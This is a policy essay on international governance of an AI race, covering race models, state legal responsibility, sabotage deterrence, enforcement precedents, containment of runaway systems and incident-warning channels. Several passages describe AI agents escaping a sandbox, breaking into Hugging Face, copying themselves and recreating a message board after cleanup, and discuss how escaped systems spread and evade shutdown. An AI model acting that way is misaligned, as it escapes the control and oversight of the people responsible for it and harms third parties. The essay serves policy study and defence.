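If one team cuts its safety from 1 to 0.8, it gains a head start of 0.2. A team with a head start of d wins with probability 1 − (1 − d)²/2, which is 68% in this case. Its chance of winning safely is therefore 68% × 0.8, or about 54%, up from 50% when both teams were completely safe. But if the other team makes the same cut, each has only a 40% chance of winning safely. Neither team gains by restoring complete safety alone, because it would then win only 32% of the time.

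The cuts continue until another one would cost a team more than it gained. This happens at:

s = µ/(e × n) = 1/2

The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team has a 25% chance of winning safely, half of what it had at the start. Both teams have acted rationally, and neither wanted the disaster.

The most surprising result concerns information. One might expect teams to take fewer risks if they knew where they stood, but Armstrong and colleagues found that such knowledge makes the race more dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

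| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks. When all teams have full information, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. In the two-team example, a leader that is ahead by 0.5 can keep a safety level of 0.5, but one that is ahead by only 0.1 drops to a safety level of 0.1 and has a 90% chance of causing a disaster.

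This result poses a problem for international inspectors, whose reports could reveal to two governments that they are nearly tied. But the result applies to information about capability. To keep an agreement, governments mainly need to know whether their rivals are taking the promised precautions, and an inspector could confirm that a laboratory had run its safety tests without revealing the scores. The teams in the model also cannot make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams could build trust, share discoveries or merge their projects, and they warn that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

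The percentages are not forecasts, because real precautions do not always slow a project down and a team that is behind can also cause a disaster. The model also leaves out everyone who is not racing. Its teams count a disaster as their own loss, but a real government might take even larger risks if much of the damage would fall on other countries.

Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which roughly expresses full enmity. They fear that officials who felt the same about AI would accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control. They say the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere at three in a million. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times as high.

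### What an inspector would have to prove

If the minister's model did escape and damage hospitals abroad, people would disagree about what to call it. In an online debate, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter describes a view that places negligent catastrophes between accidents and misuse. Another, Rohin Shah, points out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

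Lawyers have more precise terms, though they developed some of them for individuals rather than states.

| Standard | What an inspector would have to prove | The minister's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The government wanted the harm | Nobody wanted it |
| Recklessness | The minister knew of a serious risk and had no good reason to take it | The rival would have finished first |
| Negligence | A careful government would have seen the danger and acted | Nobody has agreed what careful governments do |
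| Due diligence | The government failed to use the means reasonably available to prevent harm abroad | The monitoring was not ready |

Intent is the wrong test for a race, because a minister can race recklessly while honestly intending no harm. Recklessness describes this conduct best, but it is hard to prove because an inspector must find out what the minister knew about the risk. A written warning from the engineers would be excellent evidence, but the threat of punishment would discourage governments from keeping such records, just as it discourages companies.

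A state's general knowledge of the danger is easier to prove. The members of the Security Council heard warnings about loss of control in September 2026, so none of them could easily claim later that they had never heard of it. But those warnings would not prove that a minister knew about the risk from a particular training run.

International law has no general offence of recklessness by states, so the standard of fault depends on which duty a state has broken. A state can break some duties without any hostile purpose. In 2007, for example, the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had not itself committed genocide but had broken its duty to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica.

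The International Court of Justice said in its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025 that states must act with due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment, including harm beyond their borders. This is a duty of conduct, so a state that has done everything it reasonably could does not break it merely because harm occurs. States must take more care when the possible harm is more likely or more serious. They should assess risks, notify and consult other countries where appropriate, and regulate private companies as well as public bodies. They must also enforce their rules.

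Two parts of the opinion would apply especially well to an AI race. States must actively seek the scientific information they need to judge a risk, so a capable government could not escape responsibility by refusing to ask its engineers. The court also held that the duty applies when many states together create a danger, even if nobody can work out each one's share. A racing government could not use its rivals' racing as an excuse.

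An inspector could assess due diligence without having to determine what a minister was thinking, because most of the evidence is about actions. The inspector would ask whether the government had assessed the risk, whether monitoring was available to it, and whether it had warned its neighbours.

The opinion also suggests which states could be held responsible and which could object. Hausfeld's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion*, a law firm's summary, notes that a state may act wrongfully by licensing or subsidising fossil fuels. By analogy, a government that paid for a private company's reckless training run might share responsibility for it. Another firm's account, Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*, explains that states owe the international community as a whole a duty to prevent significant cross-border harm. If the same were true of AI, a country outside the race could object to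 it without first proving its own injury.

But the opinion is not binding, and it is about the environment. The court called the climate standard "stringent" partly because the danger was "indisputably established", and scientists have no comparable agreement about how likely a superintelligence is to escape control. The duty does have older and broader roots. In 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters. The court never established who laid them, but it held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning. That principle could extend to runaway AI agents, though no court has yet applied it to them.

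In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI. They combine the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for ignoring a grave threat, with the right to life, which requires governments to protect people as well as refrain from killing them. From these they derive a duty to regulate AI's possible threat to human existence, including the work of private companies, before anyone can say how probable the threat is. They do not think the benefits of AI justify waiting.

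This argument would help an inspector, who would need to show only that a serious threat was plausible and that the government had done too little about it. But Druzin and colleagues go further than the court did, treating precaution as a general principle of law that supports a positive duty to act, while the court's climate opinion uses it as a guide to interpreting other rules. Human rights treaties also mainly protect people within a state's own jurisdiction, so they fit damage abroad less well than the duty to prevent cross-border harm does.

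Under a due diligence standard, the government should have used better monitoring if the laboratory could have installed it. But if no known method could have controlled the model, using "all the means at its disposal" might have meant not training it at all. A court would then have to decide how much risk a country may impose on the rest of the world, a question governments have not settled.

### Sabotage instead of a verdict

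A court would probably judge the minister's decision only after the harm, and might never get to judge it at all. Mutual assured AI malfunction, the deterrence part of *Superintelligence Strategy*, is meant to stop the training run, and it does not require anyone to decide what the minister intended. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state trying to dominate through AI endangers everyone if it loses control of the AI, and may be able to dictate terms to other states if it keeps control. Other states therefore have reason to sabotage the project in either case, and a government that expects sabotage may decide not to start.

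The sabotage could begin with spying on developers' messages. Hackers or bribed insiders might then corrupt a training run so that the finished model performed worse than expected. If that was not enough, a state could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply. Its final steps could be to bomb the building or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Burying a data centre would offer little protection, because a buried one would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and rivals could sabotage it in the meantime.

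Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists but must be maintained. They recommend that rivals make clear in advance how they would escalate, agree not to fortify data centres, and keep them away from cities. Inspections would help rivals avoid attacking a site that only runs everyday AI services. The nonproliferation part of the strategy, keeping chips from rogue actors, would help ensure that only rational governments took part in the standoff.

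This last condition is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. Hendrycks and colleagues expect officials in a race to risk human extinction rather than fall behind. Officials willing to take that risk might also risk having their project sabotaged, especially if they thought they could hide it until it was finished.

Deterrence also needs a clear trigger. A nuclear attack is hard to miss, but a state would have to judge from incomplete intelligence whether a rival's training run was about to become dangerous. It might attack a harmless project on suspicion, or wait for certainty and act too late.

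Secret sabotage can also be confused with an accident. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend cyberattacks partly because training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, which helps hide the attacker's role. But a government that blames a software bug for its failed run won't be deterred by the attack. It might also blame a rival for a real bug. The confusion could last for days, as it did after the break-in at Hugging Face. If a runaway agent damaged a Chinese data centre, the damage could look very much like the result of an American attack.

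Sabotage might even cause the accident it is supposed to prevent, because corrupting a model's training to make it weaker could also make it harder to control. And a state that uses AI to attack another country's power plant is misusing AI, so an international body with a security mission would have to investigate the saboteur, even if the target had been reckless.

Deterrence may describe what frightened governments might do without an agreement, but it is a less convincing substitute for one. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. If inspectors could show each government that its rivals had taken the agreed precautions, that government would have less reason to attack them.

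### Experts and developers on racing in 2026

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that 272 specialists surveyed in late 2025 put "competitive dynamics" in joint first place for severity on a list of 24 AI risks. The term means races between developers or states that make unsafe releases more likely. It scored 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers.

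The experts were also asked to estimate the chance that by late 2030 there would be catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

| Risk | If current practices continue | With pragmatic, cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |

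The 95% confidence interval for competitive dynamics, without new measures, runs from 12.0% to 21.6%. This range shows how much the average might vary with a different group of experts, but doesn't measure how accurate the average is. The three risks also overlap, because a race could lead a company to release a dangerous model, so their figures can't simply be added together.

The fall from 16.6% to 7% suggests that the experts consider racing comparatively easy to reduce. But Saeri and colleagues did not specify the measures, and the experts may have imagined very different ones. Saeri and colleagues also explain that voluntary restraint is unlikely to be enough, because a developer that slows down for safety pays the whole cost in lost business while most of the benefit goes to other people.

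Sam Altman described this problem from the inside when he spoke to OpenAI's staff in October. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* broke the story, and Huxiu gives a fuller account based on it. Altman discussed three ways in which the race might end:

- An international body like the IAEA, Altman's preference, could inspect the most advanced developers and impose safety limits once their models reached a certain level of capability.
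- The leading laboratories could merge or do their frontier research through a single organisation. Altman called this the "Demis" plan after Demis Hassabis, although Hassabis's own recent proposal is for a standards body.
- One company could get so far ahead that it could stop everyone else, or "melt" their chips. Altman named this plan after the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and thought it a very bad one. Yudkowsky had used the destruction of all such chips as an extreme illustration and said that he did not actually recommend it.

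The race model helps to compare these ways the race could end. A merger reduces the number of teams, and an inspectorate could stop teams from trading safety for speed. A company with an enormous lead could be careful without falling behind, but it would first have to gain that lead in a dangerous race.

Altman wanted OpenAI to decide within a year which direction to support. The first two plans need companies or governments to cooperate on a large scale, and Altman was unwilling to let OpenAI fall behind in the meantime. The minister with the two-month deadline reasoned similarly. But staying competitive is not reckless in itself, and Altman's remarks do not show that OpenAI skipped any particular precaution because of a rival. They also concern a company, and a government might respond differently to the same pressure.

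OpenAI has sometimes slowed down alone. In an essay of 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that in September, after an agent escaped from a sandbox, OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that the two now want all frontier laboratories to accept shared limits, so that cautious ones do not fall behind.

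Under their proposal, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before its models passed each capability threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. OpenAI would measure capability by how well a model predicts text, as Pachocki had suggested.

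Anthropic also wants safety measures to set the pace of frontier development, according to Euronews' *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent AI* (2026). In October the company promised to publish a policy framework on the speed of AI research by 15 January 2027, or explain why it had not, Huxiu reports.

Shared limits could remove much of the reward for cutting corners, but only if each developer believed the others were keeping to them. Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it.

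## Punishing violators and stopping a runaway system

If nobody punished laboratories for breaking a limit on AI development, the limit would do little to slow a race. Punishment acts on people, but an institution might also have to deal with an AI system that is already spreading.

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a small program that copied itself across the early internet. He meant it to spread quietly, but a design error made it infect the same machines repeatedly until they barely worked. It reached about 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet. That night a friend helped Morris send an anonymous message explaining how to stop the program, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Engineers at several universities analyzed the program and worked out how to block it within days. A jury convicted Morris in January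 1990, long after the network had recovered, so the conviction may have deterred other students but did nothing to stop the program.

Sanctions suit misuse because they give people a reason to change their minds. Suppose a government uses AI agents to rob foreign banks, and other countries freeze $5 billion of its assets until it dismantles the project. Its leaders can weigh that loss against what the robberies bring in and decide whether to stop. If agents had instead escaped from a laboratory in that country and were copying themselves onto rented servers abroad, freezing the assets would not remove any of the copies, and the government would probably want the agents stopped too. Sanctions could even hinder the response by keeping out foreign engineers who might help.

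Penalties can still make an escape less likely if developers know about them beforehand. Suppose a monitoring system costs a company €10 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious escape from 2% to 1%. A company that cared only about money would not buy it unless an escape would cost the company more than €1 billion. A penalty that large might bankrupt the company, and an executive who thought an escape impossible would ignore it. A regulator could instead fine the company for running without the monitor. If inspectors had an even chance of noticing each year, a fine of just over €20 million would be enough, and the regulator could impose it before any escape.

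### Enforcement against Iran, Syria and Russia

The bodies that check arms-control treaties have little power to punish. The IAEA can inspect a country and report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) looks at how this arrangement worked in three countries.

Iran is the most encouraging case, at least up to 2018. An exiled opposition group exposed its secret nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspectors confirmed that the country had broken its obligations. The Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its programme and accept extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. Sanctions influence a government only while it believes that complying will end them, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own. Wasil and colleagues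 report that Iran at first complied with the deal, as the IAEA confirmed, then complied less as the American sanctions grew harsher.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has stronger rights of access. If one member accuses another of cheating, the OPCW can carry out a "challenge inspection" with as little as 12 hours' notice. After the OPCW found that Syria had used chemical weapons, members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia used its position on the Security Council to block tougher measures.

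In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. It imposed sanctions, but Wasil notes that the OPCW opened no official investigation. Russia had lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council in a vote the year before.

Wasil and colleagues found similar problems in other agreements. Russia halted American inspections under the nuclear treaty New START in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later. Both countries said they would keep to the treaty's limits on warheads, but neither could properly check any more whether the other was doing so. The commission that handled disputes worked by consensus, so it could not rule against either country.

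This record suggests that enforcement works best against a medium-sized country that needs foreign trade and has no powerful protector. That is discouraging for AI, because the countries most able to break an agreement are the United States and China, and both can veto Security Council resolutions. Wasil still thinks an agreement could be worthwhile, because even a temporary delay to advanced AI would give researchers time to learn how to control it. Depending on international politics, they might have 10, 30 or 50 years, though nobody knows how long the work would take. This argument fits loss of control better than misuse, since criminals would still want dangerous models after researchers had solved the control problem.

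### What Iran suggests about trusted inspectors

Inspectors may fail to prevent a crisis even if everyone believes them. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, made this point in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, written during the bombing of Iran in June 2025. He writes that an “IAEA for AI” would need access to large data centres and a reputation for neutrality. The real IAEA largely had comparable access and such a reputation, and hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions about Iran, but war still broke out.

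Part of the trouble was what Brundage calls the "last mile". Inspectors could measure how much uranium Iran had enriched, but the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. Brundage expects the same problem with AI. Inspectors could probably track the ten largest data centres, but tracking the largest thousand would be much harder, as would learning that a company had switched off a safety feature because it slowed down automated AI research. The last example concerns loss of control, and counting chips would not reveal it.

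There may also be less time to react. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, which left time to negotiate. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system could take hours or even seconds, though nobody knows whether the most dangerous ones would.

Brundage slightly overstates the IAEA's access, because Iran had removed some of the agency's cameras in 2022. But later events support the argument. Iran suspended cooperation after the 2025 strikes, and the IAEA could no longer confirm the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to near weapons grade. UN sanctions returned that September, and the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026. Bombing damaged Iran's buildings, but it also left inspectors unable to track the uranium, and model weights would be far easier to move.

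### The escalation ladder in the MIRI draft

MIRI's draft treaty borrows most of its dispute procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention. To make the process faster, Scher and colleagues set deadlines in hours and days, hoping members will wait for a ruling before they act alone.

A country that receives an inquiry about a suspected violation has five days to respond. The Executive Council can then arbitrate, with help from the treaty's technical body. If the council confirms a violation, it can order extra monitoring, restrict the country's AI work, make it give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions". According to MIRI's summary, these protective actions range from visa bans and frozen assets to a cyberattack or military strike on a site where someone is developing superintelligence.

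Under the draft, a state may attack only in an emergency or after it has tried everything else. It must minimize harm to others, explain its reasons publicly, and stop once the forbidden work stops. The council reviews whether the attack was necessary and proportionate.

A country must give 12 months' notice before leaving the agreement, and the other members can use that time to make sure it does not keep the means to build a superintelligence. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal from that treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

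Most of these steps would work much better against a cheat than against an accident.

| Step | Effect on a government that cheats | Effect on a system that has escaped |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | It has to give an account that others can check | The answer may help to trace the system, if its owner knows it has escaped |
| Extra monitoring | Cheating becomes harder to continue | Inspectors may find copies on the chips they watch |
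| Surrender of chips | The project loses its equipment | Copies on those chips stop, and copies elsewhere continue |
| Sanctions | Cheating becomes more expensive | None |
| Cyberattack or military strike | The project may end | Copies at the site stop, and the logs that show where others went may burn with them |

A five-day deadline for answering a formal inquiry is short for diplomacy but long for an accident. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. If another country had sent an inquiry that day, the answer would have been due on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own security alarm went off. A government answering honestly might have said it knew of no incident.

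The rule that an attack must end once the forbidden work stops also depends on somebody being able to stop that work. A government can surrender its chips to end a bombing campaign, but not if it has lost control of its system. An attacker might even hit a data centre while its staff were shutting the system down.

MIRI could fairly answer that the ladder is meant to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence, because nobody could contain one after it escaped. One strength of the ladder for prevention is that a careless laboratory would lose its chips as surely as a malicious one. Its weak point is the council, where the United States and China could each block a ruling against itself.

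### How to contain a runaway system

Technical containment means finding, isolating and shutting down an AI system that is acting outside human control. Systems weaker than a superintelligence could also escape, and containment might well succeed against them.

Responders first need to know where the model is running. If it still runs on its developer's servers, the developer can switch it off, even if its agents have entered many foreign networks. If an agent has copied the model's weights to other machines, the developer can no longer switch off every copy.

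Detection often starts with a victim, as it did at Hugging Face. Cloud companies might notice earlier, because running a copy of a large model requires expensive chips that someone has to pay for, perhaps with a stolen account. Investigators then have to work out who developed the model, both to assign blame and because the developer knows which passwords its agents held and can recognise their behaviour from its own logs.

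Isolation falls mostly to companies. Cloud providers can suspend the accounts that the agents use, network operators can block traffic to and from the infected machines, and developers can cancel stolen passwords. They have to act at roughly the same time, or the agents can move from one provider to another. They also have to act quickly. If the number of copies doubled every 12 hours, a single copy would become about a thousand within five days, unless the copies ran out of suitable chips first.

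Somebody also needs the authority to order a shutdown at any hour, on incomplete evidence. A mistaken order could cause serious disruption. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. An engineer who fears dismissal for a false alarm will wait for more proof. Governments could reduce that fear by deciding in advance which signs justify a shutdown and protecting people who act on them in good faith.

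Recovery takes longer than isolation because staff have to restore machines from clean copies, look for anything the agents left behind, and find the cause. OpenAI rebuilt its package store in July without knowing about the agents' message board, and the agents soon made another.

Few countries seem ready for any of this. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30%, so at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and fewer than 30% had a similarly stable ability to limit what a deployed system may do. The conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, also found clear gaps in emergency response and cross-border exercises. It wants developers to keep ways for people to take over a system, return it to an earlier version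 or shut it down when the danger would be hard to reverse. The assessment leaves out military AI, and countries may have unpublished plans.

In 2025, a team at RAND, an American research organisation, studied emergency preparedness and urged governments and developers to agree in advance on warning signs and on who must act when they appear. Michael Vermeer, also of RAND, considered what governments could still do if a rogue AI had already spread around the world. The options included shutting down the internet, disabling electronics with nuclear explosions high above the Earth, and sending other AI systems to hunt the rogue one. None of these looks reliable. The first two would do enormous damage to the people they were meant to protect, and an AI built to hunt through other people's networks could itself escape control. Catching an escape in its first hours would do far less harm.

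### Duties to warn and to help

Early containment depends on other countries hearing about an escape quickly. The two conventions that governments adopted after Chernobyl are the obvious model, because they apply even when no one has done anything wrong.

The Convention on Early Notification applies when a nuclear accident releases radioactive material that crosses or may cross a border and could endanger people in another country. The state where the accident happened must immediately tell the IAEA and the countries at risk what happened, when and where. It must then pass on what it learns about the cause, the amount released and the likely path of the fallout. The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, but the five states allowed to have them under the Non-Proliferation Treaty have said they would report those too.

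Under the Convention on Assistance, a country can ask any other member or the IAEA for help, even if the accident began abroad. Any member it asks must quickly say whether it can help. The requesting country directs the work on its territory and normally gives the helpers legal protection.

Both conventions would need some changes for AI. Instruments can measure radiation at a border, but governments would have to define when an AI agent has escaped. A workable trigger might be that an agent has reached outside computers without permission and its developer cannot confirm that every copy has stopped. The first message should include the model's identity, how it spreads, which passwords it holds and how to block it. Some of this information would also be useful to criminals, so recipients would have to share it only with people who need it. The channel should not depend on the ordinary internet,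 which delayed Morris's warning until it was too late.

A duty to help would matter most to countries with few specialists of their own. If AI agents from an American company got into a Kenyan phone network, Kenya could ask for engineers who knew the model and for foreign cloud companies to suspend the accounts involved. Wasil notes that the IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre spreads information in a nuclear crisis, and thinks a similar office for AI could test crisis channels and check that developers have emergency plans.

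The notification convention sets no penalty for silence, and a government can't report an escape that its own companies have missed or hidden. But even a reluctant government might see an advantage in warning promptly, because if its country's AI agents break into another country's power grid, the victim may suspect an attack. A warning with technical details that the victim can check is good evidence of an accident, though not conclusive, since an attacker could send one too.

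### The US–China warning channel

The United States and China have agreed to set up something similar. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after talks with the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). The proposal left out export controls on chips, according to Stanciuc (2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

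Within a week, Trump and Xi had met in Washington, and both governments had announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that AI is called "super intelligence" in the American one.

In an interview published on 3 October, Bessent still described the warning system as something the United States would propose, so the governments had probably not settled the details. Stan (2026) writes in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* that the system is meant to let both governments act before a problem spreads. Bessent's talks with He had covered rogue AI agents as well as cyber and biological attacks by non-state groups. Neither government wants any of these dangers, but the system would do little about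 hacking that either government orders.

On 10 November, Bessent repeated that the US and China had agreed on a direct channel, and said they also expected to compare how they test advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Nine days later, in Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump spoke against global rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Afterwards, Bessent described a different agreement, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as a major achievement of the trip (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By early December, there was no public sign that the channel was working.

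Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the United States and China need a habit of talking before an emergency. Experience supports them, since China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

The published wording is much less detailed than the 1986 conventions. It does not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one, oblige either country to help the other, or give third countries a right to a warning. Trump and Xi could fill some of these gaps at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, though Trump said in September that he did not want an AI safety deal with China.

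## One international agency or separate bodies

One international agency could handle both the security mission and the safety mission, or each mission could have a separate body with its own staff, members and secrecy rules. The choice determines whom a government should call when it learns of an escaped AI agent.

### The case for one agency

Few people can judge whether a sandbox will contain an AI agent, and many of them could also judge whether the network it runs on would keep out a thief. Even the EU's AI Office has few such experts. Separate bodies for misuse and loss of control would have to compete for them with each other and with AI companies. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) also points out that poorer countries and campaign groups struggle to attend meetings in many places.

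A single agency would also handle all data centre inspections, for which both missions need much of the same information. Companies would have to explain their networks only once, and governments worried about spies would have fewer foreign inspectors to vet.

A central body can also have more influence. Cihon and colleagues note that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. But they suggest that the WTO may only have formalized power that states already had. The WTO also had American support, and states would have less reason to defer to an AI agency that the United States refused to join.

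The strongest reason for a single agency is that nobody may know at first whether an incident is an attack or an accident. If separate bodies handled attacks and accidents, a victim could call the wrong one.

### The case for several bodies

Large agreements take longer to negotiate. Cihon and colleagues point out that 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in 8 months in 1947, while the round of trade talks that began in 1986 took 125 parties 91 months. A central agency also gives lobbyists a single target, and if it works badly, it can prevent a better arrangement. Cihon and colleagues call a badly designed central body "a fate worse than fragmentation", but think a good one could succeed if it covered a coherent set of issues. Misuse and loss of control involve the same chips and models but different suspects, so they are only partly a coherent set.

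The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that no single institution will govern AI. A "regime complex" is a set of overlapping institutions with no central authority. It lets governments work on several problems at once, choose different members for each, and start with informal promises where a treaty would take too long. It also leaves gaps, duplicates work, and lets governments choose the forum with the weakest requirements.

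Membership matters most in deciding whether one agency should handle both missions. The United States might share warnings about escaped agents with China, but it would share intelligence about chip smuggling only with allies. The Carnegie paper predicts that broad agreement will be hardest to reach on malicious uses of AI, and suggests that more countries may join in preparing for emergencies. A separate safety body could therefore start work while governments were still arguing about inspections. But the paper does not propose separating the missions. It puts malicious use and dangers from AI itself under the same heading, "collective security", and predicts that several arrangements will share the work.

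A single agency could also make companies less candid with safety reviewers. Suppose a reviewer visits a company to discuss a near miss and notices a row of servers that the country has not declared. If the reviewer works for the inspectorate and reports the servers, engineers at other companies will be more careful about what they show the next reviewer. If the reviewer keeps quiet, the inspectorate has ignored a possible violation.

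### Separate departments at the IAEA

The IAEA handles this problem with separate departments. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Secretariat* (2019) lists six, with a total staff of about 2,560. The Department of Safeguards and the Department of Nuclear Safety and Security each have their own deputy director general, but both answer to the same director general and Board of Governors.

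The IAEA's *Organizational Chart* places nuclear security, which means protecting nuclear sites and material from thieves and saboteurs, in the same department as safety. This makes sense because governments want help against terrorists as much as against accidents. Safeguards staff work in a separate department because they treat the government itself as a suspect. An AI agency could similarly put defences against criminals and loss of control in one department, and checks on secret state projects in another.

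The agency restricts information leaving its safeguards department more than information entering it. Under its standard agreement with states, confidential safeguards information may go only to staff who need it for safeguards work. But safeguards analysts may use information held elsewhere in the agency, so a cautious government cannot assume that what it tells the safety department will stay there.

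Even so, governments under suspicion have accepted safety visits. In 2018 Iran let IAEA experts review the safety of its Bushehr power reactor, 12 years after the agency's board reported the country to the Security Council. Iran cooperated although the safety experts and the inspectors worked for the same agency. But Bushehr is an easy case, because it is a Russian-built civil power station that Iran has little reason to hide.

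A serious dispute could still make a single agency lose access for both missions. Anadolu Agency's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu* reports that the IAEA had to withdraw its inspectors from Iran. By September 2026, its only on-site verification there in more than six months had been one inspection at Bushehr in June. A government that expelled a combined AI agency over a disputed chip count might also lose contact with the engineers who could help it contain an escaped AI system.

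### Rafael Grossi's objection to global control

Many proposals for an AI agency take the IAEA as their model, but its director general, Rafael Grossi, is sceptical of governing AI globally. In an interview published on 7 July 2026 by the Russian news agency RIA Novosti, he said that the world of algorithms was so complex that it was almost impossible to take in what was happening in Russia, China and the United States. He asked how anyone could put it all in one bag and pretend to govern it.

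Grossi preferred a practical approach based on common criteria. He wanted to work with leading AI companies, as the IAEA works with Russia's state nuclear company Rosatom, to obtain minimum guarantees. He was optimistic about AI in general, and RIA Novosti reported the next day that he also wanted final decisions to remain with people. The news agency summarised his position as opposition to "global control" of AI, although the passage it quoted was about AI governance.

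The interview appeared during a two-day UN meeting in Geneva on how to regulate AI, which Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) describes. Four days after the interview, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In September António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, took a different view and called for a coordinated global effort. He warned that isolated voluntary pauses that nobody could verify would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

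Grossi's argument is strong against a body that tries to oversee every use of AI, but weaker against one that counts large clusters of chips or passes on warnings. The IAEA doesn't run the world's nuclear industry either, and it leaves most regulation to governments. His preferred approach resembles the cooperative half of his agency's work. Minimum guarantees from companies could help prevent accidents, but they would reveal little about a secret government project.

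### Does separation protect candour?

Aviation goes further than the IAEA and often splits the work between separate organisations. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, but only the Federal Aviation Administration can fine an airline or suspend a pilot's licence. American law also bars the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages.

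The evidence that people are more candid when they report to a neutral body is inconclusive. NASA's confidential scheme has received more than two million reports, but it gave pilots a neutral recipient and also waived penalties, so its success does not show which mattered more.

Denmark is a better test of whether candid reporting requires a separate organisation. In 2001 it required air traffic controllers to report incidents, protected them from punishment if they did, and made it illegal to reveal their names. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, although they went to the aviation regulator. Legal protection therefore seems able to get people to report candidly without a separate organisation. However, some of the increase must have come from making reports compulsory, and AI developers would be harder to keep anonymous.

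A better-supported advantage of separation is that investigators can criticise the regulator. Congress made the safety board fully independent of the transport department in 1975 because a crash may be partly the fault of the officials who approved an aircraft or wrote the rules. A single AI agency could have the same conflict of interest. If its inspectors approved a sandbox and AI agents later escaped from it, the agency would have to investigate its own mistake.

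### When reducing one danger increases the other

Separate bodies can also undermine each other by accident. The 1987 Montreal Protocol encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments took almost three decades to amend the protocol. Cihon and colleagues use this case to show what can happen when no central authority manages overlapping treaties.

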